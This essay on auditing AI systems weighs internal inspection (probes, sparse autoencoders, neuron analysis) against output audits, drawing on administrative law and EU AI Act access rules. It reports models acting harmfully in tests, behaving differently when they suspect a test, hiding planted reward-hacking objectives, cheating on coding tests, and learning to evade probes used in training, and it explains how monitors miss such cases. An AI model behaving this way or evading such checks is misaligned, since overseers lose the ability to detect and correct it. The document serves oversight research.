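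Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested whether newer models had improved. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic cannot be sure how they would behave in a real system.

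Logs can mislead in similar ways. Anthropic found that the automated monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning would have led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. People also have to find the right log. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents.

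Even a complete and accurate log may not contain the cause of a decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from another company, begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. Someone may have planted a false document in the collection it searches or hidden an instruction in a message, and the firm could find either in its own logs. But if someone had instead tampered with the model's training data, the log would show an ordinary question followed by bad advice, with nothing to explain it. Only the company that holds the weights and the training data could look for the cause.

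## The case for inspecting an AI's internal computation

Suppose the land agency tests two permit systems on the same 1,000 old applications, and both refuse the same 400. One system compares the number of boats on the river with the river's capacity. The other refuses every application for June, July or August, because those were the only crowded months in the old files. An auditor who compares the outputs will find no difference. If a drought then keeps tourists away one July, the first system will grant permits for the nearly empty river, while the second will keep refusing them.

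The argument for internal inspection is that identical outputs can have different causes, and the cause determines what a system will do in situations nobody has tested. The evidence about the cause is in the model's computation, where an auditor with access to the weights and activations might find it.

An output audit could have told the systems apart with one test using a quiet July, but the auditor would have had to think of that test. If an application has 30 details that an auditor could vary, testing every combination of just two values for each would take more than a billion runs. An auditor who could see that the second system responds strongly to summer dates would know which test to run.

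Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, after which it fails questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of such models and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that still knows how to attack a computer network can give the same wrong answers as one that has forgotten, but someone might later find a way to recover the hidden knowledge.

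Casper and colleagues made an early case for internal access in 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send queries. They pointed out that a query can reveal a fault by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can prove that a model has none. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the fault.

Their example of what internal access could offer concerns sycophancy. An auditor who wants to show from outputs that a model does not tailor its answers to users' politics can only collect examples. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to that claim. This would be stronger evidence, but a capable model's activations will nearly always encode what the user has just said. The classifier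 will therefore usually succeed, which shows only that the information is present, not whether it affects the answers.

### How a probe works

The classifier in that example is a probe. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the permit system infers an applicant's race, which the application does not state.

1. The auditor collects 2,000 old applications from outfitters whose race other records show, half from Black outfitters and half from white ones.
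2. The model reads each application, and software saves the activations from one layer, meaning one stage of the computation, at the last word. This gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers per application.
3. The auditor sets 600 lists aside and trains the probe on the other 1,400. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights until Black applicants mostly score near 1 and white applicants near 0. The permit system itself does not change.
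4. The auditor tests the probe on the 600 lists it has never seen. If it sorts 95 percent of them correctly, the activations contain information that goes with race.

The score for a list of activations *h* is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where *w* is the list of the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. For example, with only three activations of 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, weights of 2, 1 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.3, *w·h + b* is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. The auditor would read that as a slight lean toward "Black applicant".

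A probe that finds information correlated with race may have found something only incidentally related to it. For example, if most of the Black outfitters applied after the agency redesigned its form, the probe may have learned to recognize the new form. The auditor can guard against this by balancing the examples and testing the probe on applications from a different office.

### What internal access adds

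Goyal and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained probes to detect lies. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples. A probe also given activations from a single layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000.

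Those figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average for probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under pressure picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more examples often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. The probes had probably learned in part to detect the instruction to deceive, which would leave traces in the activations but is missing when a lie arises some other way.

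Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison by Avi Parrack and colleagues, in which deception probes with internal access only weakly outperformed black-box ones. In the lie-detection task, the reply text alone already gave average scores between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, which left limited room for improvement.

The study varied access, data and computing power (the size of the auditing network) together in this task. It did the same in its two other tasks, one on unequal treatment of groups and the other on substituted responses.

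| What the auditor wants to know | Deeper access | More data | A larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently a classifier treats two groups | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was large enough | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Whether a developer substituted the response to another input | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but only with some internal access | Rarely helped |
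| Whether a reply is a lie | The first layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

The differences make sense because a gap between two groups is a fact about outputs, so an auditor learns more about it from more outputs. But a dishonest developer picks a plausible substitute response, so the outputs alone don't reveal the switch. The exact numbers would not carry over to a permit system, because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each.

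### Finding a feature and naming it

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. It would not have suggested the summer dates to anyone who had no suspicion about them. For that, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognizable concept. A common method uses a sparse autoencoder:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations.
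2. They train a second network to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection, which it learns as it goes. Each pattern in the collection is a candidate feature.
3. For each feature, they gather the passages in which it is strongest and ask a person or another model what the passages have in common. If they all mention June, July or August, the label might be "summer months".
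4. They use the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and check.

Without the last step, the label is only a guess. The passages that activate the feature most strongly may all mention summer, even though the feature responds to any date written out in full.

A newer method produces sentences instead of labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

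These descriptions helped Anthropic work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. A log would have shown only an English question and a Russian answer.

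The descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The training doesn't directly reward truth, so the researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words and distrust single details.

Researchers have also used the method on a problem for output audits, which is that a model may behave differently because it detects a test. The descriptions contained signs that Claude took a situation for a test when its written text did not mention this. Nobody can check such descriptions against the truth. But the signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often once researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were roughly right.

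### Information a model has and information it uses

The permit officer knows that the outfitter is Black because they met at the landing site, but that alone does not show that race influenced the refusal. Similarly, a probe can find that the permit system represents race without showing that race affected the decision, since the system may not use that information.

To find out whether a model used the information, the auditor has to change it and see what happens:

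1. Run an application and pause at the layer where the probe works.
2. Shift the activations in the direction that lowers the probe's score, for example by subtracting a multiple of its weights, until the score drops from 0.95 to 0.05.
3. Let the model finish from there and record whether it still refuses.
4. Repeat this for many applications, and repeat it again with random shifts of the same size.

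Suppose a probe detects race equally well in two permit systems, and each refuses 90 of 200 applications from Black outfitters. After the shift, the first system refuses 89 and the second refuses 61. Random shifts leave both systems near 90 refusals. Although race is detectable in both systems, only the second appears to use it in its decisions.

An auditor could often learn the same thing more easily by changing the surname on the application. The internal test is more useful when an input carries two kinds of information at once. If most Black outfitters live in one distant county, for example, changing the address on an application changes both the applicant's likely race and the length of the drive to the river. Shifting the model's activations could in principle change only the information about race.

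In practice, these edits are often messy. If the probe has partly learned to read distance, the shift will alter distance as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. The description of the activations at the end of that line suggested that the model was already preparing to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This is good evidence that the activations they changed affected the rhyme, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

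A failed edit is weak evidence that a model did not use a piece of information, because the information may also be present in other layers, or spread over several words, where the edit does not reach it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), combines measurements of models' internal computation with interventions, and reports reasoning that never appears in the models' output. Such tests are therefore attractive to auditors who have learned not to rely on written reasoning.

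### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They first trained the model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers during training, whether or not the answers were good. Researchers call this reward hacking. The training used invented documents that described the behavior. The team then trained the model to hide the objective from people who tried to make it confess.

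Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send queries through the developer's interface and failed to find it.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success doesn't show how much internal inspection helped. Training data is not part of a model's internal computation, and Casper and colleagues would class it as outside-the-box access. A team that searches the training documents and finds descriptions of a model chasing high scores has done something more like finding the memo in the agency's files than reading the official's mind. To separate the two advantages, the organizers would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. They would have needed several of each, because the fourth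 team may just have been unlucky.

People can play such a game only once, since afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore introduced AI agents that can investigate a model repeatedly, and they too uncovered hidden goals. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the model from the original game using written descriptions of its activations. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and they could also succeed without the training data, which earlier agents had not managed. This is better evidence for internal inspection than the original game, though it still concerns one model with one objective that researchers planted.

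### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behavior in two ways, either with 40,000 documents describing it or with 3,000 example conversations mixed with ordinary ones. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, and the method that explicitly penalized confessions worked better.

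An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each run with ten guesses, any one of which could make the run a success. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The three best tools did not look inside the models at all. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and the best of them had the audited model continue pieces of raw text. It raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. The other two, which had the model write the user's next message or finish an answer that someone else had started, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. The five tools that used activations had mixed results:

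| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Little change, at about 34 percent |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

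An extra tool can make an investigating agent less successful by wasting its time. One of the five tools pushed the model's activations toward honesty, which often led models to admit to faults they did not have. The agent then chased these false confessions, and its overall success rate dropped to 22.3 percent. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles.

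The internal tools sometimes helped a lot. With a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, and the agent then confirmed the behavior by asking the model about specific policies. An auditor might have found the summer dates the same way, by following up an internal clue with an ordinary test. But two of the black-box tools led the agent to the same behavior in 15 runs.

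This result counts against the claim that auditors always need to look inside a model, and it should make a regulator hesitate before routinely demanding weights. But the investigator was a small model, and a better one might make more of the same clues. The best black-box tool also did especially well on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above 80 percent, probably because asking such a model to continue raw text leads it to reproduce what it read in training. As in the auditing game, the training data may explain part of this success, and a fault that developed by accident might have no document describing it.

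The planted behaviors may also have been easier to detect from a model's internals than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Evidence from the wrong case

Even accurate internal evidence can mislead if it is irrelevant to the case. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The model wrote 600 reports, covering each passage under ten conditions that had the same instructions but different supporting evidence. Some evidence packages contained labeled features and other internal readings from a second model that had processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped these packages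 so that the internal evidence came from a different passage.

The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when the evidence package matched the passage, and nearly as many when it did not. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 got at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence might be weak. The auditor could read the passage directly, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then attached irrelevant evidence to it.

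Reports based on matching evidence alone were about as correct as reports based on selected quotations and notes, but they tied their claims to the passage less well, scoring 3.25 against 4.52. Packages that combined both scored highest for usefulness, at 4.92 against 4.68 for quotations and notes alone, although misuse still rose.

Yoo also ran a causal test by copying activations from one run of the second model into another. Activations in two layers measurably affected the model's answers about whether a passage imposed a duty, but none measurably affected its answers about who held authority. The effect on duty questions disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt to address an analyst. The auditor had cited more than 90 percent of the feature labels available to it, probably because they were easy to read.

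A correct conclusion does not show that the evidence cited for it is sound. If the land agency's letter gave a sensible reason for the refusal but cited a survey of another river, a judge would want to know why the survey was there. Anyone who receives an audit report with internal evidence should ask which input and which version of the model produced that evidence. They could also rerun the audit with another applicant's activations. If the new report is just as confident, the activations did not contribute to that confidence. Yoo's auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might catch more mismatches, but the swap is easy enough to try on any auditor, including a human one.

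### How readable single neurons are

Inspecting a model's internal computation would be easier for an auditor if the model's parts had clear meanings. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. Many researchers had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so they first trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

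In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By that count, roughly 90 percent in one open language model had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new estimate preliminary and warns that it depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what one regards as a single job.

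*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives the claim more support. In that study, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another open model. From a description alone, a second model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. The paper also found that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

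Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view using a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The passages that activate it seem unrelated, but it has the same effect each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

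Auditors could start by studying the model's own neurons, without first training a second network to interpret it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Comparing neurons before and after additional training could be particularly useful if, for example, a vendor had adapted an open model for the land agency. Shone and Dunlap report that such comparisons help an auditor find hidden behaviors. But when they used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so auditors would still want probes.

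Labeling a model's neurons also does not guarantee that an auditor can follow its decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a large permit system could therefore have a good label for every neuron but far too many labels to read. Shone and Dunlap also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

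All this work on neurons used open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods apply to those laboratories' private designs, although some of the work probably transfers. A vendor can also refuse to share its weights, however readable its neurons are. Casper and colleagues suggested ways around this, such as running the auditor's analyses on the developer's servers or letting auditors work in a secure room at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

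An auditor who got that far with the second permit system might find a neuron that responds to summer dates. The first system might well have one too, since both have to read the dates on an application. The auditor would still need to switch the neuron off and count the refusals again, or submit an application for a quiet July.

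## Which of the courts' reasons carry over to AI

An auditor would need the weights from the vendor to switch off the permit system's summer neuron. A vendor that objected could cite the reasons courts have long given for not questioning officials about their thinking. Some of those reasons depend on the official being a person in public office, but others concern cost and evidence and can also apply to a machine.

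### Office, time and many minds

In its 1941 *Morgan* decision, the Supreme Court said that courts must respect Secretary Wallace's independence, much as he had to respect theirs. That reason doesn't cover a language model, which holds no office, or the company that sells it, which a court can order to produce evidence like any other business. It still partly applies when an agency uses the model, because the agency has the legal power to decide who may run trips on the river. A judge who studied the model's activations and then worked out how many canoes the river can take would be doing the agency's job. This limits what the judge may do with the evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing to collect it.

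The presumption of regularity also carries over poorly to AI. Officials swear an oath, can lose their jobs for misconduct and work beside colleagues who might report them, so a judge has some reason to trust them before seeing any evidence. An AI vendor can offer only a history of good test results, which an auditor can check.

The courts' concern about burden applies to AI, but less strongly. An agency head who spends an afternoon testifying has to put off other work, but the permit system can keep deciding applications while an auditor runs a copy of it. The weights are also the same for every applicant, so one inspection could serve thousands of people. An inspection still takes computing power, the auditors' time and the time of the engineers who answer their questions. If a vendor updated its model every month, auditors would have to keep repeating that work.

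Holmes thought it was guesswork to say what had moved each member of a Nebraska tax board. This problem is smaller with AI but does not go away. A model's decision can also have many contributors, but an auditor can switch off one part of the model and run the application again, which nobody could do with a board member. The results can still mislead. Suppose the system refuses an application because the applicant is new and lives in a distant county, and either fact would have been enough. Switching off only one of the parts that represent these facts changes nothing. The refusal disappears only if the auditor switches off both, and a model with 1,000 relevant features has 499,500 pairs to try.

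### The counterpart to lost candor

Courts protect internal advice because a junior ranger may write less frankly if the outfitter's lawyer can read the memo. A model has no career to protect, although Claude Mythos 5 was franker when investigators presented the question as a private note. Training can reduce a model's frankness more than the prospect of outside readers does.

Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If cheating still earns a high score, training may well produce a model that cheats without mentioning it, as researchers have seen in experiments. A developer who trains against a probe runs a similar risk, because the model may come to represent the same information in a form the probe cannot detect.

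The ranger writes less frankly because someone may read the memo, so courts protect frankness by keeping such memos private. With a model, however, most of the damage to frankness comes from using what inspectors read in further training. An auditor can therefore inspect the model, as long as the developer does not train on the results.

An auditor can check by keeping a probe that the developer has never seen. Suppose the developer's probe and the auditor's each flag 80 of 1,000 test decisions. The developer then trains the model to lower the developer's probe score, after which that probe flags 5 decisions and the auditor's still flags 75. The model has probably learned to avoid detection by the developer's probe while still using the improper factor. If both counts fall to 5, the training may have removed the factor, though two very similar probes could both miss it.

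This kind of secrecy is hard to maintain because a regulator who finds a fault wants the developer to fix it. If the regulator says which decisions the hidden probe flagged, the developer could also use them to train the model to evade the probe. The regulator could report the fault without listing the flagged decisions, and replace its probes from time to time.

The courts' worry about candor still applies to the people who build models, because engineers may stop writing bluntly about a model's faults if a regulator can read every message. This is a reason to be careful about giving regulators access to internal documents, but not a reason to keep them from examining the model's weights.

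### Trade secrets and security

Developers also cite two interests that have little to do with why courts protect officials. A rival could profit from learning how a company designed and trained its model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could not get the copy back. The company can choose to share its trade secrets, but a stolen model could harm people who had no say.

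Both interests affect who inspects a model, where they inspect it and what they may take away. Neither is a reason to think the inspection would be uninformative. A regulator can promise confidentiality, which *Morgan*-era agencies could not do for an official testifying in public, and auditors can work on the developer's own machines. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) describes the European Union's version of this compromise, in which oversight bodies may obtain relevant information but must keep it confidential. The outfitter, however, cannot see the evidence and has to trust the regulator's summary of it.

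### Whether the cause of a correct decision matters

Judge Silberman called an official's private motive immaterial in an ordinary case because the court judges the reasons the agency gave. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) similarly argues that fairness, trust and the ability to contest an algorithm's decision depend less on seeing the algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why the decision is correct. This is often right for someone contesting a single refusal, since the outfitter can dispute a boat count but would not know how to dispute an activation in the model.

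The argument works only if the system's decision has a justification that people can assess. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, points out that machine learning finds correlations that make no intuitive sense, such as a link between the fruit people buy for breakfast and the shoes they like. Under administrative law, a rule should have some rational connection to the harm it is meant to prevent, and Bell doubts that people would accept a law without one, even if it predicted the harm well. If the permit system refused companies with long names because such companies had more accidents in the old files, the agency could cite an accurate statistic but could hardly give a reason for the refusal.

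The purpose of the review also matters, because a court usually looks back at one decision, while an auditor often has to say whether an agency should let a system make thousands more. The system that refused every summer application may have been right each time the river was crowded. Its reasoning hardly matters to an outfitter who applied in one of those months, but is very important to anyone deciding whether to keep using the system through a drought. The courts' argument that motive is irrelevant therefore applies fairly well to appeals against single decisions but badly to the approval of systems.

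### The debate over a double standard

If courts accept an official's stated reasons, it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that people who want algorithms to be transparent overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The reasons people give are often rationalizations. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it, and research suggests that news coverage sways judges about as much as jurors. People still find such reasons useful, so Zerilli and colleagues would ask algorithms for the same kind of explanation, such as which factors counted, how heavily, and what would have had to change for a different result. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They allowed for stricter rules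 if machines became far more accurate and less biased than people.

Psychologists have found some support for the first part of this. Emma Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. That may explain the double standard, but people can hold a sensible standard for a bad reason.

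Günther and Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in 2021. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor gave it the wrong angle. To prevent another crash, an engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. The kind of explanation people give for each other's actions, that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it, leaves this out.

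Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models combine inputs in ways that match no ordinary idea, so an explanation in everyday words may only loosely approximate what the model computed. They accept that a person's neurology can sometimes explain behavior better than reasons do, for instance when a disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But people can often examine and change an algorithm's design, which they cannot do with a brain, so they bear more responsibility for the algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy only in a note, although it may be the clearest difference between the two cases. Questioning officials under oath about their private thoughts intrudes on them, while reading a model's activations intrudes on no one, as far as anyone knows.

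Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that the hidden parts of human minds are at least stable and familiar. Human prejudice follows patterns that judges have learned to recognize, while the worry about AI is that it "will take our racism and run with it". This difference is a good reason to doubt that the evidence listed in *Arlington Heights* will always be enough. Hill overstates the variety of AI systems a little, because every copy of one model version has the same weights, whereas two permit officers may differ considerably. The argument is strongest just after an update, when a familiar product may contain an unfamiliar model.

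Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should have to understand every neuron before using a system. But courts left officials' thinking alone largely because asking about it was intrusive and expensive and produced poor evidence, not because they had already learned everything useful about it. If inspecting a model costs less and its results are easier to check, regulators can ask for more than courts did without treating anyone unfairly.

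Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, reaches a similar view from administrative law. Congress and the courts supervise agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims, and people who delegate decisions to AI are in a similar position. Procedures can partly make up for the overseer's ignorance, because a court can check that an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons even if the judge could not have made the decision. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems, and suggests that interpretability and monitoring of written reasoning could offer a fuller guarantee of this than human agencies can.

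Caputo presents this as a preliminary sketch, and it leaves out part of why reason-giving works for agencies. Under *Chenery*, an agency must defend its decision on the reasons it gave. Nothing holds a language model to its reasons, but an auditor can test whether they affected its decisions. The auditor could take 200 applications that the system refused for the stated reason that the river was over capacity, halve the boat counts and submit them again. If 170 now succeed, the stated reason was probably real, whereas if only 30 do, the system was mostly refusing for another reason.

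### Europe's staged access to source code

The EU's AI Act contains a rule for looking inside that somewhat resembles the bad-faith exception. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category with extra requirements, and to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale. The text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, current to July 27, 2026, gives these authorities full access to a provider's documentation and training data, within the limits of what their work requires. Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), an authority must:

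1. make a reasoned request
2. need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
3. have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient

Because an authority does not have to show that the provider did anything wrong, the rule is closer to the part of *Overton Park* about decisions made without findings. It also does not require the authority to have evidence of bad faith before looking for it. A provider could still delay the process by sending more documents each time the authority asks for the code, though the authority can answer that the checks so far have proved insufficient.

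Source code is also not the best evidence about a neural network, because it shows how engineers built and trained the model, while most of what the model learned is in the weights. Other parts of the Act come closer to allowing internal inspection. The European Commission's *Annex 7* allows notified bodies, the outside organizations that assess some high-risk systems before sale, to obtain the trained model and its parameters once all other reasonable means have failed. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A further European Union regulation lists weights among the things the Commission can request for these evaluations. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations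 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer may get |
|---|---|---|
| *Overton Park*, if the agency made findings | A strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior | Officials' testimony |
| *Overton Park*, if it made none | No showing of bad faith, but usually no better way to review the decision | Testimony or a written explanation |
| Article 74(13) | Necessity, and other checks exhausted or insufficient | Source code |
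| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Necessity, and all other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient | The trained model and its parameters |
| Article 92 | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risks | Access that can include weights |

Article 74 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in practice, enforcement must also wait until each country has set up its authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 74(13) unchanged but postponed the requirements it helps enforce. Those requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. Until then, an authority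 could hardly show that it needs source code to check compliance. Providers of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

The 2026 regulation also gives the AI Office responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation to open a formal investigation, but it can use its powers before that, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can request source code, which a company may refuse to provide, or require it through a binding decision. During an inspection, it can also ask employees for explanations on the spot, whereas American courts seldom let a challenger question an official.

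A European outfitter might not benefit from Article 74(13), because the regulation's preamble seems to treat software that scores applications for public permits as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

### How much a probe's flag proves

The courts' worry about unreliable evidence carries over to AI, since probes are sometimes wrong too. But an auditor can estimate a probe's error rate by testing it on cases with known answers, while nobody had such an estimate for Secretary Wallace's memory.

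Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of the refusals in which an improper factor, such as race, secretly played a part, but also flags 5 percent of clean refusals. An auditor runs it on 10,000 refusals, of which 200, or 2 percent, are improper. The probe flags 180 of those and 490 of the 9,800 clean ones, so 180 of its 670 flags are correct, or about 27 percent.

Suppose the auditor first runs paired tests and reads the emails, then applies the same probe only to refusals where this evidence puts the chance of an improper factor at 30 percent. Among 1,000 such refusals, the probe flags 270 of the 300 improper ones and 35 of the 700 clean ones, so about 89 percent of its flags are correct.

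A flag from the probe multiplies the odds of an improper factor by 18 (90 divided by 5). Odds of 2 to 98 become 36 to 98, and odds of 30 to 70 become 540 to 70. A flag makes an improper factor more likely than not only if the other evidence already puts the chance above about 5 percent. It makes one 90 percent likely if the other evidence puts the chance at about 33 percent.

This supports a threshold for acting on internal evidence. A regulator who overturned every flagged refusal in the first group would be wrong nearly three times out of four. A follow-up test, such as switching off the factor and running the application again, would help. If that test confirms 80 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the false ones, it leaves 144 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so about 75 percent are right. The two tests must make different errors, however, and a second probe trained on the same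 examples might repeat those of the first.

Courts require a strong showing before anyone questions an official, partly because the questioning is itself a burden. This reason applies much less to AI, because running a probe on a copy of a model disturbs almost nobody. A regulator could therefore require much less evidence for an inspection than for a penalty.

### Four rules for when to look

Even a low threshold for looking would miss systems that cause no suspicion. Suppose complaints and output audits cast doubt on 500 of the 10,000 refusals, and 150 of these are improper. The other 50 improper refusals are among the 9,500 that nobody suspects. With the same probe, four possible rules would produce roughly these results:

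| Rule | Refusals inspected | Correct flags | False flags | Improper refusals not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Inspection on suspicion | 500 | 135 | 18 | 65 |
| Random inspection | 500 | 9 | 25 | 191 |
| Routine inspection of everything | 10,000 | 180 | 490 | 20 |

Auditors who rely only on the record can still act on what they can prove from outputs and logs. This approach makes sense if the question is about outputs, tests can cover most situations the system will meet, and mistakes are easy to reverse. It also makes sense if the internal tools are poor. If a probe wrongly flagged 40 percent of clean refusals, even a suspicious case would have about a 50 percent chance of being a real problem.

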